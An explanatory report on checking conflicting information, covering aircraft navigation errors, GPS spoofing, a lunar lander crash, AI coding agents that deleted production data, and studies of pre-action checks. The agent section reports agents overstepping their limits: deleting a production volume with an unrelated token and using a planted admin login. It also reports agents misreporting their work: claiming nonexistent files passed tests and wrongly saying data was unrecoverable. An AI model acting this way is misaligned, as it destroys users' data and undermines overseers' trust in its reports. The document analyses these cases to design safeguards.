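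This type of error has happened on other flights. Airbus knew of 13 cases since January 2010 on aircraft without the upgrade, and all of those crews landed visually. In 2007, an Airbus A320 left Sydney with a heading error of about 40° after maintenance staff aligned it to the wrong longitude. A controller noticed that error too. These are only the reported cases that caused trouble, so they don't show how many typing errors the checks caught.

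### False satellite positions

The Airbus upgrade depends on GPS being more reliable than a pilot's typing. That was a safe assumption in Sydney, but it is less safe near a war zone. According to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, disruptions to satellite navigation rose significantly from August 2023, particularly for flights over or near conflicts. Pudhari News's *Aircraft Fake Signals Increasing* (2026) explains that militaries transmit fake signals to mislead enemy drones and missiles, and passenger aircraft receive them too.

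Interference can be either jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals and leaves the receiver with no position, or spoofing, which imitates the signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk because crews take longer to recognize it and sometimes get no warning.

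Counts of the problem differ a lot:

| Source | What it counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| IATA | Losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights | 28.1 in 2021, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| OPSGROUP, a network for flight crews and operators | Spoofed flights per day | 300 rising to 1,500 in 2024 |
| The Wall Street Journal (2024) | Affected flights per day | A few dozen in February 2024, over 1,100 in August |
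| Pilots' federation president, in Pudhari News | Affected aircraft per day | About 900 in July 2026 |

The IATA series is the most consistent because it comes from aircraft data, not voluntary reports. It suggests that the rise nearly stopped in 2025, although late data could still raise the figure. But it counts lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. The figure of 900 a day is harder to interpret. *We Need A New Way To Fly In A GPS-Jammed World* (Werner, 2026) gives the same number, from CNN, for flights that experience jamming. *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* (Careen) puts the 2025 total at 38.7 million flights, or 106,000 a day, so 900 would be a little under 1%. The affected flights aren't spread evenly, so crews that regularly fly over the Black Sea or the Middle East will see far more interference than this average suggests.

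### How one false position spreads

Many aircraft handle a disagreement in the opposite way from the A330 in Sydney. A presentation published by UNOOSA (2024), the United Nations office for outer space, describes the flight computer's logic as an "availability switch". The computer uses GPS whenever it is available and turns to inertial navigation or ground radio beacons only when it is not. A spoofed signal still counts as available, so the computer can follow it and ignore a correct position from the beacons.

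The error then reaches systems that have little to do with steering. Boeing (2026) lists effects including wrong positions, changes of time and date, false terrain warnings and a wrong weather display. GPS signals also carry the time, which is why clocks are affected. The Wall Street Journal found pilots' reports of clocks resetting to earlier times. A wrong clock can disrupt the text messages between crews and controllers, because those messages depend on GPS time.

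Hytten, in *GPS spoofing*, an article from Norway's aviation regulator, recommends inertial navigation as a safety net. However, some aircraft continually correct the inertial position with GPS. This removes drift in normal flight, but it can also let a false signal corrupt the backup. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which OPSGROUP set up, therefore advises crews to switch off this hybrid mode where they can. It also advises them to set the clock to internal time.

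A false position in flight makes the terrain warning system look up the wrong piece of ground, just as the captain's typing error did. The Wall Street Journal describes a Boeing 777 over Pakistan in which a "pull up" warning sounded at 32,000 feet, higher than any mountain on Earth. IATA notes that the system can also stay silent when it should warn. Unlike a false alarm, a missing warning gives the crew no sign that something is wrong.

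### Learning to ignore "pull up"

Crews normally respond to a "pull up" warning at once, because at low altitude there may be no time to discuss it. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (July 2024) described crews as "starting to get used to ignoring" warnings that they had always followed. In later findings, published in a document hosted by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the group called the degraded terrain warnings the greatest safety concern and described an "increasing normalization of risk". In July 2026, Pudhari News reported that pilots were beginning to treat the warnings as normal.

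OPSGROUP also surveyed almost 2,000 flight crew members in 2024. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) reports that about 70% rated their concern about spoofing as very high or extreme, and 91% rated it as at least moderate. This is good evidence that crews are worried, though worried people may have been more likely to answer. It doesn't show how often crews ignore warnings. Measuring that would require flight data on what crews did after each warning. IATA reports a proposal to analyze terrain warnings linked to spoofing and jamming, which would be a start.

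Some crews go further and switch off part of the system in advance. To prevent false alerts at cruising altitude, the workgroup advises crews with an approved procedure to inhibit the look-ahead function, which uses the aircraft's position and a terrain database. Setting the flight computer to ignore GPS isn't enough, because the terrain system can keep using the false position.

Switching off the terrain warning is sensible at 32,000 feet, where there is nothing to hit and the warning must be false. The danger comes during the descent. The workgroup found that the terrain system may not work properly after spoofing, even when the real GPS signal is back, and that the receiver can appear normal while it still holds false data. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than half an hour to recover, in which time an airliner covers around 400 km. A crew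 can therefore leave the spoofed area and start an approach among mountains with either no look-ahead warning or one they have learned to distrust over the past hour.

Safety officials told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that spoofing had disrupted flights but hadn't posed major safety risks. That was a reasonable conclusion from the record at the time, but it provides little evidence about a defence that matters only on the rare flight that is really heading for a mountain.

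A working backup also doesn't guarantee a safe landing. On 14 May 2026, a small medical plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico before dawn, killing four people, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that pilots had notice of the jamming. Experts said the crew should have been able to land safely with ground-based navigation or by sight. Investigators won't identify the cause until their final report in 2027, so it isn't yet known whether the jamming contributed. The crew had lost a signal, which is a different problem from receiving a false one.

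The European Space Agency is developing JASPER, a tool to recognize suspicious signals and warn pilots in the cockpit, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026). *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes an onboard monitor that logs the symptoms of interference and where they occurred. The log helps engineers but doesn't stop a crew from following a false position. For now, IATA recommends cross-checking with radio beacons, inertial navigation and the view outside, and confirming the position with air traffic control before troubleshooting. Talking to the controller doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Over Sydney, the first officer switched off the two units after the controller had helped the crew establish that their main headings were wrong.

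### The rim of a lunar crater

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The lander estimated its altitude and also measured it with onboard sensors. As it flew towards its landing site, it crossed a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude rose sharply as the ground dropped away.

The measurement was right, but the software had a filter that rejected any altitude too far from the lander's own estimate, according to ispace's (2023) analysis of the flight data. The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if a sensor broke. It treated the jump in measured altitude as a sign of a broken sensor and rejected the altitude measurements from then on.

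According to the lander's own data, the rest of the landing appeared to go well. It slowed to less than 1 m/s, upright, as planned, but when its estimated altitude reached zero, it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 km takes about 80 seconds and ends at around 125 m/s.

Some news coverage blamed the wrong component. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* attributes the crash to an altitude sensor that "got confused" by the rim. Drawing on ispace's press release and media briefing, Mehta writes in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser rangefinder correctly measured the change in altitude at the rim of Atlas crater and that the software filtered it out. A better sensor would not prevent a repeat, because it would measure the same jump and the software would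 reject it too.

The museum robot's entropy filter failed in the same way after a simulated kidnapping, but the robot had time to recover, whereas the lander had limited fuel.

ispace traces the design problem partly to a change of landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. The company ran many simulations, but they didn't adequately include the terrain along the new route. A 3 km jump was therefore something that the software had no reason to expect from a healthy sensor.

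The lander kept descending after its software estimated that it had reached the ground, which showed that the estimate was wrong. Software could respond to that contradiction by using the rangefinder again, and it would have received a series of steady readings around 5 km. But the lander may not have had enough fuel left at that point for a second descent and braking, so the crater rim is a better place for a check.

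### What a third source adds

Suppose two sources give altitudes *a* and *b*, and the true altitude is *x*. Each source has its own error, so *a* = *x* + *e*ₐ and *b* = *x* + *e*ᵦ. Their difference is

*a* − *b* = *e*ₐ − *e*ᵦ

The difference between the two readings doesn't depend on the true altitude. If they differ by 3 km, the first source may be 3 km too high, the second may be 3 km too low, or each may be off by 1.5 km in opposite directions. Measuring the difference more precisely doesn't show which source is wrong.

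When two sources disagree, a third can help show which is probably wrong. Suppose each source is badly wrong once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, and a wrong source is equally likely to give any of 100 distinguishable wrong values. If two sources agree and the third differs, either the third alone is wrong, or the other two are both wrong and happen to give the same wrong value. The first explanation is about 100,000 times as likely (1,000 × 100).

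Now suppose the two sources that agree share an input that is wrong once in 1,000 times. A single error in that input is enough to make both wrong in the same way. The two explanations are then equally likely, so having a third source doesn't help show which is wrong.

Counting how many instruments agree is a mistake, because several may depend on the same source. Over Sydney, three inertial units put the aircraft thousands of kilometres from its true position, and a vote among all the position sources could easily have placed it in South Africa. But all three units relied on the position the captain had typed in, so they counted as only one source against two, the compass and the radar. Similarly, when an aircraft's GPS is spoofed, the flight computer, the map display and the terrain system may all agree because they use the same GPS receiver.

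If there is no third instrument, knowing how often each source fails can help identify which one is wrong. The ATSB cites research in which people made errors in 3% of attempts to key in a seven-digit number, and in 1% of routine operations that required care. An 11,000 km GPS error in Sydney would have been extraordinary. So when the typed position and the GPS position disagreed at the gate, the typed one was much more likely to be wrong, and the Airbus upgrade is right to favor the GPS position. Over the Black Sea in 2026, a sudden disagreement between GPS and inertial navigation suggests that GPS is wrong. No fixed rule about whether to trust GPS over the other source is right in both places. If somebody spoofed the GPS signal at an airport, the rule that would have saved the AirAsia X flight could reject a correctly typed position.

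Physical limits are another kind of prior knowledge. An airliner flies about 15 km a minute, so a position that jumps 150 km in a minute is false, whatever the receiver's status display shows. A false position that drifts away slowly would pass this test, and would also be more likely to make a hybrid inertial system's position wrong.

For the lander, the missing knowledge was the shape of the ground. For example, if a craft flies level 8 km above a crater floor and the land outside is 3 km higher, its rangefinder should measure 5 km outside the rim and 8 km inside. Software that assumes flat ground registers a 3 km error at the rim. Software with a terrain map predicts the change to 8 km, so the reading matches. With the map, a reading that stayed at 5 km would be suspicious.

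The error in that example was in the assumption about the ground that connected the rangefinder to the estimate of the craft's path, and neither source was itself wrong. Comparing two sources nearly always involves such an assumption, which deserves suspicion along with the sources.

Using a terrain map creates another problem, because the software has to know where the craft is on the map. If the craft is 1 km short of its estimated position, the map predicts the jump too early, and for a short time a correct map and a correct sensor would differ by 3 km. The software therefore needs to tolerate a brief mismatch, for example by ignoring the sensor for a few seconds and then accepting it again if its readings are steady and fit the map. ispace's filter had no effective way to accept the sensor again after rejecting it.

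When the disagreement remains unresolved, the safest choice is an action that works whichever source is wrong. A crew that hears "pull up" in cloud near mountains can climb, which is right if the warning is real and usually harmless if it's false. The captain over Sydney worried that an abrupt climb would take him into other traffic, but unlike a crew in cloud, he could see the ground. The AirAsia X flight ended safely because the crew could land in Melbourne using radar guidance in clear weather, without relying on the faulty navigation system. The lander had no action that was safe in both cases. Cutting the engine is correct on the surface but causes a crash from 5 km, and descending slowly at 5 km only uses up the fuel.

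## Software agents that acted on the wrong system

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands. It relies on names, such as the address of a test database or the path of a folder. In the incidents below, the damaging commands worked, but a name referred to something the agent apparently didn't expect.

Acting on the wrong system accounts for a minority of reported failures. In *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues sorted 290 public reports of agents misusing files. A wrong command or path played a part in 27 of them. In 50, the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and in 130, a safety policy was missing or badly set. A report can have several causes, and people chose which accidents to report, so these counts aren't accident rates.

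### A live database in the scratch slot

In July 2026, an agent wiped the database of a developer's personal website. According to Antipov, the developer had connected Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, directly to the live database at the hosting service Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the structure of the tables. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of that structure by replaying the project's past changes in a scratch database, which Prisma empties first. The agent had given the live database's address as the scratch database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database.

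All 22 tables lost their contents. Prisma then started to rebuild them from an outdated folder of changes. Two tables that the folder didn't include, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared.

We can only infer from the command what the agent believed. It may have mistaken the live database's address for that of a test copy, or it may have known which database it was and not realized that Prisma empties whatever database is in that slot. Printing the database's name would help with the first mistake but perhaps not with the second.

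The agent could have covered both cases by comparing the scratch database's address with the main database's and stopping if they matched. Madden notes that Prisma's manual already warned against using the same value for the two addresses. Counting the rows in the users table would also have worked, since a scratch database shouldn't have any users. The agent reported the damage unprompted within minutes, so it could probably have checked the same information before running the command.

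The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the case, but two of them seem to retell the third, the developer's own Reddit post.

### PocketOS: a staging task and a production disk

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database, the live one that customers use. The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

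The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor. It was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, when it found credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a delete request with the volume's ID. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know the token could delete anything.

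When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume, which held the production database.

An explanation like this is weak evidence of what the agent believed at the time. In a frontpage discussion of the Gemini case below, one commenter argues that a model asked for its reasons will just imitate a person answering. Another replies that the model can at least reread the record of the session. Both have a point. The record can show that the agent looked nothing up before the deletion, but it reveals what the agent thought the volume was only if the agent wrote that down beforehand.

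The token gave access to the whole account, so the agent could presumably have queried Railway to find out which environment and service the volume belonged to. Printing the ID wouldn't have been enough, because "3d2c42fb" doesn't show either one without a lookup.

### The folder that may never have existed

In July 2025, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI tried to create a folder and move a user's files into it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent failed to create the folder but acted as if it existed, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files.

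If a destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Moving *a.txt* to *archive* then produces a file called *archive*, and moving *b.txt* to *archive* replaces that file.

Listing the destination folder before the first move would have shown that it was missing. Listing it after the first move would have shown a file in its place, while every other file was still safe. Gemini later wrote that its security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder. If the destination was outside, the listing might have failed too, but that failure would also have been a reason to stop.

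The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, published what he presented as the full session, which is more than most such reports offer. The cause is still partly a guess. Gemini wrote that the folder command had "likely failed silently", and Gupta warned that he had written his own analysis with AI help and knew almost nothing about how these Windows commands work.

### A production database with a test name

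In July 2026, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to generate sample data for local testing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* records his report that the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that emptied the users table of his live database. The project's setting for the test database contained the live database's address.

Here the agent had a decent reason for its assumption, because the project itself labelled the database as a test. A check would have had to go beyond the label and cover either the host the address led to or the number of users in the table.

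Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, based an experiment on a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes. They built two copies of a project, one whose tests use the production database and one whose tests use a temporary database. Running the tests was an ordinary step in both copies. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 sessions where they used the temporary one.

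That is good evidence that a shared database is enough to cause this harm, but it can't prove what happened at Replit because the researchers didn't have the company's logs.

Names can also change meaning partway through a task. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the path to a user's personal folder, at a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. OpenAI based this account on an investigation of the reports, which makes it stronger evidence than a model's apology. Printing the full path just before the deletion would have shown that it was the wrong folder.

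### Wrong target, too much access, no way back

In most of these incidents, the agent was mistaken about which system it was acting on and had excessive permissions, and the amount of lasting damage depended on the backups. One way to separate the effects of these three factors is to change one at a time and ask what would have happened.

| Incident | If the agent had known what the name led to | If the agent had had narrower access |
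|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Prisma | No wipe | A read-only login would have blocked the wipe, but also the repairs the developer wanted |
| PocketOS | Production safe, though nobody had asked for any deletion | Railway would have refused the request |
| Gemini CLI | No files overwritten | Little difference, because moving these files was the task |
| Lemos | Only test data at risk | The live database would have refused the clean-up |

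PocketOS is the least clear-cut example because the agent's plan was also bad. It went looking for a token and deleted a disk to solve a login problem. Correct knowledge of the disk would only have limited the damage.

Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and Crane first had to restore a copy that was three months old. Abdelwahab reports in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered all the data. The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

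People also can't rely on the agent to tell them what is recoverable. Fortune (2025) reported that after the Replit deletion, the agent told the user a rollback wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data.

### Print the target and compare it

The most direct check is to query the system for details of the agent's current connection. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, `SELECT current_database(), current_user, inet_server_addr();` returns the database name, the account and the server's network address. The agent or a script compares these values with the intended target and stops if any differ.

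The comparison needs a list that didn't come from the same settings as the command. In Lemos's case, a script that read "test database" from the project's settings and checked the connection against it would have found a perfect match, because it would only have tested whether the settings were internally consistent. An independent check would use a list of live servers kept elsewhere or, better, a list of servers that an agent may wipe. The second list is safer because it blocks any server that nobody remembered to add, while a check against the list of live servers would let that server through.

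A name can be correct and still uninformative. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, had small open-weight models work on a simulated shop. In Valkey, one of the databases they tested, the live data was in database 0, where every connection starts. Of the 57 Valkey trials that ended in permanent loss, 23 involved a command that was meant to empty staging but emptied production instead. Printing the current database number would have shown "0", which helps only if the agent knows what database 0 contains. The researchers note that they chose this layout, so the share is weak evidence about Valkey in general.

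A label stored inside the database, such as a table containing only the word "production", is harder to mix up than an address. But a test copy made from a live backup has the same label, which causes false alarms. If someone puts a test system into live use without changing its label, the check fails to detect that the system is live.

An agent can also read correct information about which system it is on and still go ahead. Wang and colleagues added notes after each tool output. Most of the harm remained when the note gave only the fact. When it named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database, harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An unrelated note of the same length left harm between 83% and 98%. People who already knew what the trap was wrote the useful warnings, so this is close to a best case. It seems safer to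 have the script block the command on a mismatch than to print the host and rely on the agent to draw the right conclusion.

### Read back each result

Read-back means checking the actual state of a system after a step to see whether the step did what it should. It suits work done in small stages, such as the operations on Gupta's files. It doesn't help with a single irreversible request, like the one that deleted the PocketOS volume, because the check comes only after the data is gone.

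Agents often don't check which system they are acting on, or don't learn from the result. In 68% of the 152 reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it continued as if nothing had happened.

Read-back also fails when it uses the same wrong view as the action. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's report, describes an agent that said it had implemented several new files and showed passing tests. The user checked the disk separately and found none of the files. The agent later said it had treated a shadow copy of the file system as the real one. This explanation also came after the fact, but the user's finding doesn't depend on it. A read-back should therefore use a different route from the action, such as a separate program that lists the files on the disk.

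A check can miss a step that nobody took. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* (2026) describes eight agents that each converted one project and correctly reported success, although none updated the shared record of the work.

### Preview and count

In February 2026, an agent working for the course provider DataTalks.Club ran a Terraform command to destroy the servers listed in an outdated record. Kaya and colleagues recount that the command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. Terraform can preview what a command would destroy before running it, and a production database in that preview would have been hard to overlook.

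The simplest check is to count the rows a clean-up would affect. Suppose a test database normally has 40 users and the live one has 12,000. A rule that blocks any clean-up affecting more than 100 rows would catch the mix-up, whatever the database is called. The limit has to suit the actual sizes of the databases, though. This one would block every clean-up of a full-sized test copy and allow the deletion of a new business's 30 customers. The count also has to cover every affected table. Lemos's clean-up used an option that also empties every table linked to the users table, so counting only users would understate the damage.

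Running a preview can destroy data. The Prisma command that wiped the 22 tables was a comparison, the kind of command a careful person runs before making a change, and it wiped them while preparing the scratch database. It helps to check which system a preview will act on before trusting it.

The preview should also come from the system, not the agent. In cmdaltr's *I let Claude delete my local OneDrive*, the user accepted Claude's table of which folder belonged to which installation and ran the deletion on the wrong one. The user, who described themselves as "a human in the audience", had relied on the agent's summary instead of listing the folder, which would have taken 30 seconds.

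Zhong and colleagues built a more thorough version, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents found and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent but still needed the user's approval to take effect. This protects files on the user's machine, but it would not stop a delete request sent to a hosting company.

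### Type the name

Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name. This works for people because they have to recall what they meant to delete. But they don't have to recall it if they copy the name from the prompt, and people who confirm many prompts tend to copy by habit.

An agent can also type the name that a confirmation prompt asks for. Madden describes older database tools whose error messages included the option that skips the warning, and agents used it. But requiring a name could still help if the agent has to send it together with the ID. An agent that believes it is deleting the staging disk would send the staging name with the production ID, and the server could reject the pair. This check fails if the agent first looks up the name from the ID, unless it notices that the name isn't the one it expected. And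 where a live system has a test name, as in Lemos's project, typing the name would reinforce the agent's mistaken belief that it is working on a test system.

Any rule that stops destructive commands on production will also stop legitimate ones. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that deleted tables on production systems during debugging. The developer had just made both tables for temporary use, and nothing of value was lost. The team had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Researchers have begun to measure how well automatic command checks distinguish legitimate deletions from harmful ones.

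### Would separate credentials make the checks unnecessary?

Many developers would say that the problem is what the agent can access, not what it checks. If the agent's login works only on the test database, any other database will refuse it, whatever the agent believes. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach. Madden, whose company has announced a service for this, calls removing them "the real fix". After its incident, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions and the published app now use the same name for the database address, but with different values. The agent can therefore no longer pick the wrong database by following the name.

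This argument is mostly right. A restriction applies to every action, including the ones nobody thought to check, and it doesn't depend on the agent paying attention. It would very likely have prevented the losses at PocketOS and in Lemos's project.

The first of its three weaknesses is that somebody has to put the right key in the right place. Lemos's project had a separate setting for tests, as a properly separated project normally would, but that setting held the live address. Crane similarly didn't know what his token could do, and accounts differ on whether he could have limited it. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one project or environment but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

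Agents can also find and use credentials that weren't meant for them. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's login in a database table and gave the agents limited accounts. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the login in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the login, mostly to make a change that its own account couldn't. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, and their models were far weaker than the ones in the incidents, but the behavior closely resembles what happened at PocketOS.

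Finally, some work has to happen on the live system. The developer in the Prisma case wanted the agent to repair live content, and Gupta wanted his real files moved. Limiting the types of command an agent can run helps only partly. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, using accounts that couldn't drop or flush whole data sets prevented any loss of original records on Valkey and on Kafka, a message-streaming system. On four other databases the loss hardly changed, because the accounts could still delete individual records. The accounts covered both staging and production, so the study doesn't measure the effect of separate logins. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found no controlled comparisons to support its advice on containing agents, only incident reports and descriptions from individual organizations.

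Separate credentials let people check the target less often, though they still need to check it. Whoever sets up the agent can log in with its credentials, try to reach the live database and make sure the attempt fails. In Lemos's project, the attempt would have succeeded. This test takes a minute and needs repeating only when the settings or credentials change. The checks before individual actions can then focus on irreversible changes to things the agent is meant to have access to.

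A delay before a deletion takes effect is often less of a burden than another question. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when a person deleted them through its website, and after the PocketOS incident it extended this to deletions requested by programs. The delay helps only if someone notices in time. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users became aware of the harm, users noticed immediately in 83% of them and only later in 10%.

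## Checking an agent's commands, edits and clicks before they run

Narrow credentials and backups limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't prevent mistakes in the files and programs it is supposed to use. An agent can edit the wrong lines of a file, or click where a button used to be, without triggering an error message. Several studies from 2026 measure how often these mistakes happen and how many a check can catch before the action runs.

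### Three tests for a command

Silent failures are hard to count because nothing reports them. Althoubi therefore decides what the correct effect of each action is before running anything, then classifies every trial as a success, a clean failure (an error message and no change) or a silent failure.

The first part of the study covers 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 are valid commands from a public collection of examples. Althoubi made the rest by breaking commands in four ways, with 1,986 of each type: a program that doesn't exist, a syntax error, a made-up long option and a made-up short option. (Options are switches that change what a command does, such as `--recursive` or `-r`.)

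The checker runs three tests:

1. Does the shell accept the command's syntax? The shell can answer this without running the command.
2. Does the program exist on this computer?
3. Does the program's help text list every option in the command?

| Tests | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
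| Syntax, program and all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |

The usual 2.5 milliseconds per command don't include reading a program's help text for the first time, which can take almost three seconds.

The first two tests caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. They look for two of the four types of error, and those types made up half of the invalid commands in the test set. Althoubi also used the same two shell tools to confirm that these commands were invalid, so the tests were bound to catch all of them. These types would make up a different share of the mistakes agents make in practice.

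All 198 false alarms came from the third test, when the checker failed to find a real option in the help text. A system can still block any command that fails either of the first two tests with little risk of stopping a good one, although the second test doesn't recognize, for example, shortcuts that a user has defined. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command for the first two errors and only warning the agent about an unknown option.

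### Line numbers and quoted text

The second part of the study is about edits to files. Suppose an agent reads a program and generates an edit to replace lines 40 to 52. Before the edit arrives, somebody inserts one line near the top of the file. The target lines are now 41 to 53, but the edit still replaces lines 40 to 52. It deletes the line before the target block, which might be the one that checks whether the user has permission, and leaves the last line of the old block below the new code. The editing tool reports success because it did replace lines 40 to 52.

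The agent could instead quote the 13 lines it wants to replace. The tool then searches for that text, finds it at lines 41 to 53 and replaces it. If somebody has changed the block itself, the search finds nothing and the agent gets an error.

A line number is correct only for one version of the file, and the first edit fails because its line number refers to an earlier version. The quoted text provides a small independent check, since the tool compares it with the current file.

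Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first determined the correct final file, then shifted lines or changed the indentation in the original file, and finally applied the edit.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
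| Closest match to the quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The remaining edits failed without changing the file. All four methods worked every time when the file hadn't changed, so the table covers only cases where it changed between reading and editing. The study doesn't measure how often this happens, but an agent can cause it on its own by adding a line in one edit and then using the old line numbers for the next.

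Even in unchanged files, edits that identified the function to replace by name targeted the wrong one in 12.7% of cases because some files contained two functions with the same name.

Exact quoting looks poor in the table because the tool can't find the quoted text when the indentation changes. Accepting the closest match solves this, but it becomes dangerous when an edit has several separate pieces. Each piece then quotes less text, and the silent failure rate rises from 2.3% to 39%.

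Quoted text can also occur twice in a file. The zeros in the table depend on refusing the edit in that case. When the tool took the first match instead, about 2% of the edits went to the wrong place without an error. Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, refuses an edit unless the match is unique, or is at least 90% similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the runner-up. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for taking the closest match. The extra refusals are usually worth accepting, because the agent can read the file again and send a new edit.

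A version check could make it safe to edit files by line number. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes writes that go through only if the record still has the version the agent read. An editing tool could apply the same rule to files and refuse any line-numbered edit if the file has changed since the agent read it.

### What a valid command can still do

The errors in both parts of Althoubi's study are artificial. Althoubi also looked at 42 commands and 9 edits that a Claude model had written, and all of them were valid. With such a small sample, as many as 7% of the model's commands could still be invalid. And because the sample contained no errors, it can't show how many real errors the checker would catch.

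A bigger limitation is that the three tests check only whether a command can run. A valid command aimed at the wrong database passes all of them, as the command that wiped the developer's 22 tables in July presumably would have. Catching such commands requires either a list of permitted targets or a check that considers what the user wanted, and the latter generally needs a language model.

### BLACKSWAN: looking for evidence against an action

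*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Heo et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount on the bill and the names on the invitation, and both are right. But one guest cancelled by message, so the agent is about to charge somebody who wasn't there. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to look for evidence against the action, because a search for supporting evidence would find plenty.

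Their method, BLACKSWAN, makes the agent do this before every action that changes something. Actions that only read data go ahead as usual. For the rest there are three steps:

1. The model writes down what the action should accomplish.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong and ties each one to a part of the code, such as the variable that holds the guest list. It can't look anything up during this step.
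3. It tests each suspicion against what it has already observed, or makes new read-only requests, and marks the suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or undecided.

One confirmed suspicion blocks the action. The agent then writes a replacement using the evidence it found, and any replacement that changes something goes through the same steps. Undecided suspicions don't block an action, because they typically concern things nobody can know beforehand, such as whether the network will fail.

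Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN mainly in AppWorld, a simulation with nine apps in which agents carry out errands for fictitious users. They compared it with an agent that has no check (ReAct), an agent with a playbook of lessons from training tasks (ACE), and a checker that looks for evidence that the conditions for an action hold (ACCORD). All of them used the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B. On the 417 harder tasks:

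| Tasks completed | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Playbook | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| Confirming check | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

ACCORD's code wasn't public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its description. BLACKSWAN also beats the 69.8% that ACCORD's developers reported, by 14.9 points.

A further experiment tested the search for counter-evidence and the written list separately. When the model didn't write its list before testing, it completed almost the same share of tasks whether it looked for evidence against the action (72.7%) or for it (72.6%). With a written list, the figures were 81.6% and 76.0%. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that a model that raises and checks its doubts at the same time tends to raise the ones it expects to dismiss easily. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that the runtime checks an agent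 wrote for itself mostly covered what it already had in mind.

BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Many of BLACKSWAN's rejections must have been useful, since more tasks succeeded, but the higher success rate doesn't show how many were false stops. The last action of each task gives a better idea. BLACKSWAN rejected it in 2.9% of the tasks that succeeded and 20.7% of those that failed, so it rarely interfered at the end of a good run but let most of the bad ones finish. ACCORD did worse than chance, rejecting the last action in 4.1% of successful tasks and 1.8% of failed ones.

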